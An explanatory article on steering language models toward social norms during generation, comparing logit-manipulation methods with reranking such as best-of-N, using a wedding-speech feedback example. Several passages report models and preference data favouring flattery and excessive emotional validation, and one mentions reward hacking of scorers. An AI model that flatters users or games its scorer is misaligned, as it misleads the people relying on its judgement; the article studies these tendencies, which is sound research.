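# Steering language models toward social norms at generation time: changing word probabilities versus choosing among candidate replies

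## What does it mean to steer a reply toward a social norm while it is being written?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. People ask chatbots, which run on language models, for advice and for opinions on their work as well as for facts, so the replies fall under the norms of ordinary conversation, which are shared expectations about what one may say to whom, and how. Steering at generation time means influencing a reply while the model is producing it, without retraining or otherwise changing the model, which is called the base model. One approach, logit manipulation, changes the probabilities of the possible next words as the reply is generated. Another, reranking, has the model generate several complete replies, scores them and chooses one by score. Other methods lie between the two.

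### How a language model produces a reply

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, its neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$P(x_{t+1} = v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'})}$$

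Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose someone has asked for an opinion on a wedding speech, and the reply so far reads "Your speech is". If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "wonderful", "long" and "terrible", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same amount to all three changes nothing. A gap of 1 always makes the token with the higher logit about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

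The model then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. Developers can adjust how random the pick is by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the gaps between logits double, and the chance of "long" in the example falls from 24% to 12%. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token.

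After picking each token, the model adds it to the text and computes new logits. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The next word is "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with a probability of 0.33. Once the model has picked "all", the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77. This dependence matters for tact because praise is the natural continuation of a reply that begins "Your speech is wonderful", and plain sampling cannot go back and delete "wonderful".

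The probability of a complete reply follows directly. As Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, set out, it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$P(w_{1:T} \mid W_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, W_0)$$

Here $W_0$ is the initial text and $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply. A model therefore assigns a probability to every possible reply as well as to every next token. Logit manipulation changes the individual factors of this product, while reranking leaves them unchanged and chooses among complete replies.

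### Where people can influence a reply

Developers can steer a model toward a social norm as early as training, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train the model on good example answers. They then collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use it to adjust the first model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it produces answers people would prefer. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that this process is expensive and that developers may have to repeat it for each application or user population, or whenever the requirements change.

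An operator can also state a norm in the prompt. Most chatbots have a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places, unseen, ahead of the user's message. It could include "be kind but honest about people's writing". As Jurafsky and Martin note, this changes the context and the network's internal activity but not the weights. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to balance both. In all three families, the models' word choices shifted in the expected direction, but further than people's do when they take on the same goals, so an operator who asks for kindness may get flattery.

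During generation, a developer can alter the network's internal activity, change the logits, or let the model finish several replies and choose among them. Choosing has a limit because, as *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) notes, sampling-based methods depend on the base model's ability to produce good candidates. If every sampled reply is flattering, the developer can only choose a flattering one.

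The reasons for steering a reply while it is being written are mostly practical. The model's weights stay fixed, so one model can serve products that need different manners. An editing tool for professional writers, for example, may call for a frankness that would be out of place in a wedding-planning app. A company can also revise a norm without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues add that most of these methods carry over from one model to another, and that some are easier to interpret than retraining. These advantages do not make the steered replies better than those of a retrained model.

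### Three kinds of norm

Norms differ in how much knowledge of the situation they take to apply. A flat prohibition, such as a ban on slurs, takes little because it holds whatever the topic, and a list of forbidden words catches the most obvious violations.

"Soften criticism, but do not hide it" is a different sort of rule, since it forbids no particular word and its application depends on the situation. Sociologists and linguists explain such norms with the concept of face, the self-image a person wants others to respect in conversation. Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, defined face as the "positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter, and observed that people expect one another to protect it. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, compared Tamil, Tzeltal and English and argued that polite speech in every society rests on the same few principles,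 chiefly the protection of face. In their theory, the right degree of softening depends on the power one person has over the other, the social distance between them and the size of the request (*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, 2026), so a sentence that suits a close friend can offend a stranger.

Local customs are even harder because nobody states them. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) describes a group of college friends who respond to bad news with a practical next step or a diagnostic question. A newcomer who offers sympathy, which is usually considered polite, seems awkward in that group.

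### The wedding speech

The situational kind of norm is where most of the difficulty for steering lies, and one small case shows why. Someone shows a chatbot a wedding speech a week before the wedding. It is warm and has one very good story, but it runs to fourteen minutes, which is far too long. The person asks, "Is it any good?" A model could return any of these replies:

- Tactful criticism: "The story about the missed train is lovely, and people will remember it. The speech is too long, though. I'd cut the section on school and aim for six minutes."
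- Flattery: "It's wonderful! Don't change a word."
- Bluntness: "No. It's far too long and the guests will be bored."

A filter for offensive language passes all three, because none of them contains an offensive word. What separates them is what the asker learns and how much the answer hurts. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a mathematical model of this conflict. In their model a speaker who has to judge someone's poem or performance tends to choose the utterance $w$ with the highest total utility:

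$$U_{total} = \omega_{inf} U_{inf} + \omega_{soc} U_{soc} + \omega_{pres} U_{pres} - C(w)$$

$U_{inf}$ measures how well the listener can work out the speaker's true opinion from the words. $U_{soc}$ measures how good a result the words imply, and so how pleased the listener will be. $U_{pres}$ rewards wording that makes the speaker appear to have the intended mix of honesty and kindness, and $C(w)$ is a small penalty for length. The weights $\omega$ represent how much the speaker cares about each goal. When the work is good, the same words can be both honest and kind. When it is poor, flattery scores high on $U_{soc}$ but low on $U_{inf}$, and bluntness does the reverse.

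People who want to be both honest and kind about a poor performance often use indirect phrases such as "it wasn't terrible", but that would be a poor answer about the speech. Participants in the experiment could choose from only eight phrases, four adjectives with and without a negation, so they had to be vague to be gentle. A chatbot isn't limited this way, so it can praise the story, say clearly that the speech is too long and suggest a cut. The tactful reply is appropriate because the asker has a week left to act on it. Flattery would spare the asker embarrassment now but risk it later in front of the guests. The blunt reply identifies the fault, but it hurts more than it needs to and doesn't help with the revision.

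Whether a reply is appropriate depends on the situation, so it cannot be judged from the wording alone. Ten minutes before the toast, with no time left to edit, reassurance may be the considerate answer. The blunt reply may be best for a professional speechwriter who has asked for a harsh reading.

Steering a reply toward a social norm can also mean making it less polite. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave models the same kind of feedback task. Human judges preferred the models' free-form answers to those of other people in 66% of comparisons. But the models relied too heavily on hedging and distance where people would build rapport, and they sometimes kept the softened wording when the goal was purely to inform. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, measured a stronger tendency in responses to requests for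 personal advice: eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of their answers on average, against 22% for human respondents. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the figures are not a reliable guide to current products. But if a model already softens too much, pushing it toward politeness makes its replies more flattering and less tactful.

### The scorer

To steer toward the tactful reply, a system needs some way to recognise it. That is the job of the scorer, meaning any program that rates how well a reply fits the norm. It may be a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a second language model that acts as judge. A third option is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. The usual way to fit a reward model assumes that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores,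 $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Softmax, which converts token scores into probabilities, can also convert the scores of two replies into the probability that a person prefers each one. A gap of 1 between the scores corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply.

Both approaches depend on a scorer. Reranking uses it to choose among finished replies. Logit manipulation uses it earlier, to identify which next tokens lead toward a reply that fits the norm. Some methods use the difference between two language models as the scorer, with one model favouring the wanted style and the other the unwanted style.

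A scorer that reads only the reply cannot tell whether "It's wonderful!" is flattery or a fair opinion. It also needs the speech and the question. Judging is also easier when the criterion is narrow. For example, it is easier to judge whether a reply hedges than whether it hedges too much for this person and this speech. When Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label behaviours such as hedging and emotional validation, it matched the majority view of three human annotators more than 83% of the time on each measure.

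A scorer also reflects the preferences of the people whose judgments it was trained on. Cheng and colleagues examined the preference datasets that developers use to align models and found that the choices recorded in them also favor replies that protect the user's face too much. A reward model trained on such choices may well rank "Don't change a word" first.

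## How does changing the next-word probabilities work?

Logit manipulation takes place after the network has computed the logits for the next token and before softmax turns them into probabilities. At that point, a program adds some amount $b_v$ to the logit of each token $v$. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, adding to a logit multiplies a probability:

$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)\, e^{b_v}}{\sum_{u} P(u)\, e^{b_u}}$$

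Here $P(v)$ is the base model's probability for the token and $P'(v)$ is the steered one. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, so a token without a bonus becomes less likely whenever another token gains. The program repeats this adjustment for every token of the reply.

The methods differ in whether the amounts $b_v$ come from a list of words, a classifier, a pair of smaller language models, or an estimate of the score the finished reply will get.

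### A fixed bonus for listed tokens

The simplest design needs only a list of tokens $L$ and a number $\delta$:

$$b_v = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } v \in L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a chatbot has begun its answer about the wedding speech with "It's", and only three tokens can follow. To make replies kinder, the operator gives "lovely" a bonus of 1.5.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logit with bonus | Probability with bonus |
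|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 2.0 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 0.31 |
| boring | 1.5 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| lovely | 1.0 | 0.19 | 2.5 | 0.51 |

The bonus multiplies the odds of "lovely" by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, and makes it the most likely next word. It also makes the model more likely to start flattering. A tactful answer about a fourteen-minute speech has to mention the length, but the bonus has made "long" less likely. The model could still continue with "lovely, but too long", but it could now easily continue with "lovely! Don't change a word" too, and nothing in the list makes one more likely than the other.

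Programmers who use OpenAI's hosted models can apply this method with a single setting, which on supported models gives any token a bias between −100 and 100. At either extreme, the bias outweighs ordinary differences between logits, so the token becomes almost certain or almost impossible. Because a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens, someone who wants to discourage "boring" may have to list several variants. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may not offer the setting. Microsoft says the reasoning models on its cloud service support neither this setting nor the option to see token probabilities. Without these features, customers cannot use the more elaborate designs either.

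A fixed bonus can also damage the text. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) tried a slightly more general version on a small chit-chat model, giving each word a bonus equal to a weighted sum of its features, such as how rare it is or whether it is a question word. To get more questions, they raised the scores of "how", "what", "who" and similar words, and of the question mark. A positive weight could produce "What???????" or "Who? When? How?". A negative weight also discouraged "I'm learning how to knit", which contains "how" but isn't a question.

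Rewarding rare words had mixed results. When a user mentioned studying law, the unsteered model answered "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a moderate weight on rare words, the model added a sensible question about how long the user had been studying. With a higher weight, it answered "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". Replies turned into nonsense at different weights in different examples, so no single weight was safe for all of them.

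In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) found a similar weakness in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They gave a fixed bonus to words on a topic list, then counted how many other words related to the topic appeared in each text. The average was 0.14, compared with 0.22 for unsteered text, because the model often just repeated the listed words. Human raters scored the steered text's fluency at 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for Yang and Klein's own method. If kind words got the same bonus, the model could likewise repeat them without making its reply any kinder.

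### Reweighting by a classifier

A classifier can make the bonus depend on the rest of the reply. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a word given an attribute to the probability of the attribute given the word:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; P(a \mid x_{1:t})$$

Here $a$ is the wanted attribute, such as formality, $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $x_{1:t}$ is the same text with the candidate token added. The sign $\propto$ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The first factor on the right comes from the base model and the second from the classifier. The bonus added to the candidate token's logit is the logarithm of the classifier's probability.

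Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced PPLM, an early gradient-based predecessor of these methods, in *Plug and Play Language Models*. It starts from the same rule but changes the logits indirectly. At each step, a small attribute model uses the network's internal activations to estimate how likely the text is to have the wanted attribute. The program computes the gradient, the direction to move the activations to raise that estimate. It shifts them in that direction, usually three to ten times, and then computes new logits. With a negative tone as the target, the prompt "The potato" led to "The potato is a pretty bad idea."

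Without safeguards, PPLM soon starts producing unnatural text that the attribute model still rates highly. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the base model's predictions, and blended the steered probabilities with the original ones. PPLM was also slow. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured 3.1 seconds per token on the largest GPT-2, compared with 0.06 seconds without steering.

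Later designs change the logits directly instead of the activations. This requires a classifier that works on unfinished text. Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, trains one on fragments of labelled texts. It labels every opening fragment of a formal text "formal", so the classifier learns to predict from a fragment whether the finished text will be formal. During generation, FUDGE applies the classifier to the text so far plus each of the 200 most likely next tokens. It then multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's probability that the finished text will be formal.

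In the wedding example, suppose a classifier for tact estimates the chance that the finished reply will be tactful at 40% after "It's long", 10% after "It's boring" and 50% after "It's lovely". Multiplying these by the base model's probabilities and rescaling gives 62% for "long", 9% for "boring" and 29% for "lovely". The blunt "It's boring" becomes much less likely, while "It's long", which still mentions the fault, remains the most likely opening.

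Predicting the finished text lets the method choose words that suit what comes later. In one of Yang and Klein's tests, the first line of a couplet ended in "fear", and the model had to write a rhyming second line of exactly ten syllables. After seven syllables, FUDGE wrote "pretty clear" instead of just "clear", so the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable.

The FUDGE test closest to a social norm was to make English translations of informal Spanish conversations more formal. With a translation model already adapted to such conversations, FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48, and the translations stayed as close to the human reference versions as before. The gain was modest, and many of the changes only corrected capital letters or punctuation. A separate model that rewrote the finished translations reached a formality score of 0.97, but its output often lost the original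 meaning, and its similarity score against the references fell by more than half.

In their experiment, Yang and Klein assumed that formality didn't depend on what the speaker had said in Spanish, so their classifier took only the English as input. That assumption is reasonable for formality, because a sentence on almost any subject can be formal. A classifier for tact would also need the speech and the question. The formula allows for these extra inputs, but someone would have to train the classifier.

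Classifying every possible next token is also expensive. An ordinary classifier handles one text at a time, so a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens would require 20,000 runs for each word of the reply. FUDGE reduces the work by considering only 200 candidates. Krause and colleagues' method, GeDi, instead uses a class-conditional language model, which learns from texts that each begin with a label, or control code, such as "positive" or "negative". The program runs this model twice at each step, once with the wanted code $c$ and once with the unwanted code $\bar{c}$. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

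$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c) + P(\bar{c})\,P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar{c})}$$

Suppose the codes are "polite" and "impolite", both equally common, and the text so far fits them equally well. If "lovely" is four times as likely under "polite", then its probability of belonging to the polite class is 80%. GeDi uses this number to reweight the base model:

$$P'(x_t) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

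An exponent $\omega$ above 1 strengthens the steering. Krause and colleagues also adjust the class probabilities for the length of the text and remove candidate words that fit the desired class poorly. The procedure took 0.095 seconds per token, more than thirty times faster than PPLM.

Comparing two codes also cancels out some quirks of the training data. A model trained on film reviews tends to give "cinematic" a high probability, but that probability is about the same under the positive and negative codes, so the comparison doesn't favor the word. Krause and colleagues could therefore use a film-review model to control the tone of passages that continued books. When they generated text directly from that model, it read less like a book.

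### Adding the difference between an expert and an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, also used two contrasting models but skipped the classification step. They trained a small "expert" on text with the wanted attribute and a small "anti-expert" on text with the unwanted one. At each step, all three models compute logits for the next token, and the program adds the difference between the two small models to the base model's logits $z$:

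$$P'(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\right)$$

Here $z^+$ are the expert's logits, $z^-$ are the anti-expert's, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The same rule in terms of probabilities is

$$P'(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A token gains when the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does. Suppose the expert's logit is 1.5 higher than the anti-expert's for "lovely", 1.5 lower for "boring", and equal for "long". With $\alpha = 1$, the probabilities become 59% for "lovely", 36% for "long" and 5% for "boring". A pair of models trained on kind and unkind comments could easily produce logits like these, which would again make flattery more likely.

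The bonus changes with the context, which gives this method an advantage over a list of forbidden words. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the next word could be "her" or "his". Neither word is offensive, so a list would have no effect. But a model trained on toxic comments gives more weight to "her", which could begin a description of an assault, and subtracting its logits makes that continuation less likely. The program first discards tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, so the two small models cannot introduce a word that makes no sense.

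Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 with 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations of each. An automatic classifier rated at least one continuation as toxic for 52% of prompts without steering, 22% with GeDi and 13% with DExperts. Steering also raised perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for another language model to predict and a rough indicator of poor fluency. Perplexity was 25 without steering, 32 with DExperts and 60 with GeDi. A version of DExperts trained on about 650 toxic comments reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi, so an operator may not need much data to steer away from a particular kind of rudeness.

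The norm against toxicity is close to a flat prohibition, and steering a model away from bad text is easier than steering it toward good text. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used prompts that had always led the base model to write negative text. The full method produced positive continuations 36% of the time, but only 4% of the time when they replaced the expert with the base model and kept the anti-expert. A developer would therefore probably need good examples as well as bad ones to steer a model toward a norm such as tact.

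Such steering can turn criticism into flattery. In a preliminary trial, Liu and colleagues used their positive and negative models to try to rewrite sentences while keeping the content. "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" became "A very nice restaurant", which leaves out the complaint. One likely reason is that only the base model received the original sentence. The expert and anti-expert received only the new sentence as it was being written, so they could favor a pleasant tone, but their adjustments could not be based on what was missing.

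### Adding a value function to the logits

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) based the bonus on how good the finished reply is likely to be. Their method uses a value function, which estimates the final score from an unfinished reply. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_{1:t}$ the reply so far and $r$ the score of the finished reply, then the value is the average score over all the ways in which the base model might continue:

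$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) \mid y \text{ begins with } y_{1:t} \,\right]$$

The method then looks for next-token probabilities $\pi$ that lead to a high value but stay close to the base model's probabilities $p$. For each possible next token $z$, let $V(z)$ be the value of the reply with that token added. Apart from a constant, the quantity to maximise is

$$\lambda \sum_z \pi(z)\, V(z) \;-\; \sum_z \pi(z) \log \frac{\pi(z)}{p(z)}$$

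The first sum is the expected value after the next token. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the steered distribution has moved from the base model's, and it is zero when the two are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets how much movement a higher value justifies. At the maximum, no small shift of probability from one token to another can improve the total. This requires $\log(\pi(z)/p(z))$ to equal $\lambda V(z)$ plus a constant that is the same for every token, which gives

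$$\pi(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{\lambda V(z)}$$

The bonus for each token is therefore $\lambda V(z)$. At $\lambda = 0$, the rule leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. FUDGE's rule has the same form, with $\lambda = 1$ and the logarithm of the classifier's probability in place of $V(z)$.

An accurate value function could reverse the effect of the word list. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to a tactful reply about the speech and 0 to any other. Suppose also that the base model produces a tactful reply 60% of the time after "It's long", 20% of the time after "It's lovely" and never after "It's boring". With $\lambda = 3$, the bonuses are 1.8, 0.6 and 0, and the probabilities become 83% for "long", 9% for "lovely" and 8% for "boring". "Lovely" becomes less likely because most replies that begin with it are flattery. The same formula would push the model toward flattery if the scorer rated it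 higher.

In practice, nobody can check every continuation, so developers train a network to estimate the value. Mudgal and colleagues compared two ways to train it. One, which follows FUDGE, samples complete replies from the base model, scores them and trains the network to predict the final score from every fragment. The other, CD-Q, uses the fact that a fragment's value is the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It trains each estimate to match the estimates one token later, and uses the actual score only at the end of the reply.

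Both kinds of estimate were weak for social qualities. Mudgal and colleagues tested them on pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The full reward model picked the preferred reply 71% of the time and the value functions 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The test used finished replies, which are easier to judge than fragments. Steering each token worked well for making replies longer. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it improved little on the other methods, and using the value function to choose among short continuations worked better.

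Newer evidence also suggests that how the scorer is trained matters. Chittepu and colleagues compared three token-level methods on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. CD-Q performed best when GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. ARGS did poorly, which they attribute to its scoring fragments with a reward model trained only on complete replies. PARGS trains its scorer on fragments but assumes that a fragment of the preferred reply is always better than a fragment of the rejected one. That assumption can fail, since "It's lovely" can begin both a tactful reply and a flattering one. When separate reward models rated the replies, all three methods produced more harmless but less helpful replies than the unsteered model.

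### SWAI: a list built from labelled text

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, returned to the fixed bonus but let data choose the words. Their method, SWAI, needs no additional model. It first builds a table by counting how often each token appears in texts with the wanted label, such as "polite", and in all the others. The raw score $s(v)$ compares the odds of finding the token in the two groups:

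$$s(v) = \log \frac{c_1(v)}{N_1 - c_1(v)} - \log \frac{c_2(v)}{N_2 - c_2(v)}$$

Here $c_1(v)$ is the token's count in texts with the wanted label and $N_1$ is the total number of tokens there, while $c_2(v)$ and $N_2$ are the same numbers for the other texts. An and colleagues add a small amount to each count so that rare words do not produce extreme scores. They then divide the score by an estimate of its uncertainty:

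$$S(v) = \frac{s(v)}{\sqrt{1/c_1(v) + 1/c_2(v)}}$$

The division gives more weight to words with plenty of evidence. Suppose the two groups of texts are equally large. A word that appears 60 times in polite texts and 20 times in the others has a raw score of about 1.1, as does a word that appears 3 times in polite texts and once in the others. After the division, the common word scores about 4.3 and the rare one about 1.0.

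During generation, SWAI takes the base model's 100 most likely next tokens, ranks them by their scores in the table and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top 50. Because only likely tokens are eligible, "please" gets a bonus only where it could plausibly come next. In a test on reading level, accuracy rose from 65% with a bonus of 1.0 to 85% with 1.5, then fell at higher settings.

For politeness, An and colleagues built the table from online requests that people had rated. They then tried to produce polite, neutral and impolite versions of such requests, each up to 50 tokens. GPT-4o labelled each text, and accuracy is the share of texts whose label matched the target.

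| Method | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAI | 77.2% | 25.9 | 79.2% | 31.9 |
| DExperts | 68.8% | 15.6 | 71.4% | 21.7 |
| Prompting | 56.7% | 18.6 | 49.5% | 38.8 |
| GeDi | 22.1% | 52.0 | 15.6% | 64.7 |

SWAI hit the target most often on both models, but DExperts produced more predictable text (lower perplexity), as did prompting on the larger model. GeDi hit the target less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing randomly among the three labels. SWAI's accuracy depends on the information in its table. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy fell by 25 to 36 points, depending on the target. When they used the impolite table for polite text and vice versa, it fell by about 50 points.

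The comparison with prompting is weak evidence about current chatbots, because both Llama models lacked instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Given the prompt "rewrite the following text to be polite", such a model may continue the text instead of rewriting it. An instruction-tuned chatbot would probably respond much better to the same prompt, so the 20-point advantage on the larger model may not carry over.

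The judge may also have favoured SWAI. An and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for signs of politeness such as greetings, thanks, apologies, "please" and softer phrasing with "could" or "would". The highest-scoring polite tokens in SWAI's table include "Thanks", "please", "Hi", "could" and "sorry", so SWAI added many of the words that the judge was told to reward. An and colleagues checked the judge against human annotators and a second model, but only for reading level.

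The table also picked up words that have little to do with politeness. "Map" and "maps" are among the fifty most polite tokens, and "evidence" and "revert" are among the fifty most impolite, probably because of what people were discussing when they made the requests.

The test measured politeness as a style of wording. GPT-4o rated how polite a request would sound to a typical recipient, without knowing who that recipient was. Feedback on a wedding speech also has to be honest and useful, neither of which the test measured. "Great" is among the highest-scoring polite tokens, so SWAI would probably give it a bonus after "It's" whether or not the speech was good.

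## How does choosing among finished replies work?

Reranking scores finished replies, so it doesn't need to predict, as a value function does, whether a reply that begins "It's lovely" will continue with tactful criticism or flattery.

### Best-of-N

The simplest version, best-of-N, has three steps:

1. Sample N replies independently from the base model.
2. Score each reply.
3. Send the reply with the highest score.

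Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, write the last step as

$$y_{BoN} = \arg\max_{y \in Y_N} r(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $Y_N$ is the set of N sampled replies and $r$ is the score.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a scorer needs to rank replies correctly, but its scores need no particular scale. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the choice unchanged. In logit manipulation, doubling every bonus would change the text.

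The procedure also needs no access to logits, so it works with hosted models that don't expose them. The software described in Red Hat's *Chapter 6. Improve model accuracy with inference-time scaling*, for example, runs best-of-N on any model available through an OpenAI-compatible interface.

Suppose a chatbot samples four replies about the fourteen-minute wedding speech, and a scorer rates their tact. The numbers here are invented.

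| Reply | Tact score | Average log-probability per token | Chance under soft best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The train story is lovely, but aim for six minutes." | 3 | −1.4 | 64% |
| "It's good, though perhaps a touch long in places." | 2 | −1.1 | 24% |
| "It's wonderful! Don't change a word." | 1 | −0.5 | 9% |
| "No. It's far too long." | 0 | −0.9 | 3% |

Best-of-N sends the first reply. The last two columns matter only for the variants.

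### Filters, mixed scores and soft selection

A filter discards every reply whose score falls below a threshold. A threshold of 1.5 removes the flattering reply and the blunt one, and the system can then choose between the other two by another criterion, such as helpfulness. Filtering suits flat prohibitions, where a reply either breaks the rule or does not. If no reply passes, the system must sample again or send a stock answer.

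Another variant adds a measure of fluency to the norm score, which guards against replies that score well for tact but read badly. The usual measure is the log-probability that the base model gives the reply. Each extra token lowers this total, so designers usually correct for length, for instance by taking the average per token. If the system adds the fluency score in the table's third column to the tact score, the tactful reply still wins, with 1.6 points against 0.5 for the flattery. If it first multiplies the fluency score by 3, the flattery wins, because "It's wonderful!" has the highest fluency score, so a heavy weight on fluency brings back the base model's habits that the scorer was supposed to correct.

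Soft best-of-N, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, picks at random but favours high scores. In the notation of Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the chance of sending reply $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

This is the softmax function again, applied to N replies instead of a whole vocabulary. The table's last column uses $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0$, each of the four replies has a 25% chance, and at $\lambda = 3$ the tactful one has 95%. As $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches best-of-N. (The original paper uses the same letter for a temperature, so there a small $\lambda$ gives best-of-N.) Unlike best-of-N, this version depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Random choice sometimes sends a worse reply, but it limits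 the damage when the top score is a mistake. Khalaf and colleagues use it to protect against reward hacking.

### Whether the samples include a good reply

All these variants can only choose from what the base model has written. If a fraction $p$ of its replies to a given prompt is appropriate, the chance that N independent samples include at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

The term $(1 - p)^N$ is the chance that every sample fails. When one reply in five is appropriate, 16 samples include a good one about 97% of the time. When only one in fifty is appropriate, the chance is about 28% with 16 samples and about 64% with 50. Reaching 95% takes 14 samples in the first case and 149 in the second.

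Each prompt has its own fraction $p$, so an average over many prompts can mislead. Suppose a chatbot writes tactful feedback 40% of the time on half of the speeches it sees, and never on the other half. Its average $p$ is 20%, which would give 97% coverage with 16 samples if it applied to every speech. Actual coverage is 50%, because more samples don't help with the second half.

At a sampling temperature near zero, the model writes almost the same reply every time, so 16 samples are little better than one. A higher temperature gives the scorer more varied replies to choose from, though some will be nonsense.

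Kanai and colleagues observe that best-of-N doesn't actively search for better replies, because it draws every sample from the same distribution regardless of how the scorer rated earlier ones. Sriraman and Block judge a method by its win rate, which is how often its reply beats a comparison reply. They show mathematically that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method that can only sample and score, provided the scorer usually agrees with the true preference on pairs of typical replies. But N has to be very large when the base model rarely writes the kind of reply that would win.

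### Whether the scorer picks it

Finding one good reply among sixteen is harder than judging a single pair. Suppose only one of the sixteen replies is tactful, and the scorer ranks it above any given rival 95% of the time. If the scorer's errors were independent, the tactful reply would beat all fifteen rivals only 46% of the time, since $0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$. But the errors are correlated because the tactful reply has the same score in every comparison, so the true chance is between 46% and 95%.

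Sampling more replies makes it more likely that at least one is good, but it also adds bad replies that the scorer might wrongly rank first. This risk is small when good replies are common, because any of several could rank first. If good replies are rare, though, even a modest error rate can cancel much of the gain from sampling more.

### How far best-of-N moves the model

The KL divergence between the steered replies and the base model's has a simple upper limit:

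$$KL \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula follows from ranks. Give each reply a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's replies that score lower. The rank of an ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of N samples ranks below $u$ only if all N do, which has probability $u^N$, so its rank has density $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old one, which is 1 everywhere:

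$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With natural logarithms, this gives about 1.84 for N = 16 and 2.93 for N = 50. The calculation treats ranks as continuous, but real replies can repeat. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is then an upper bound. For example, a model that always writes the same reply has a divergence of 0 for any N.

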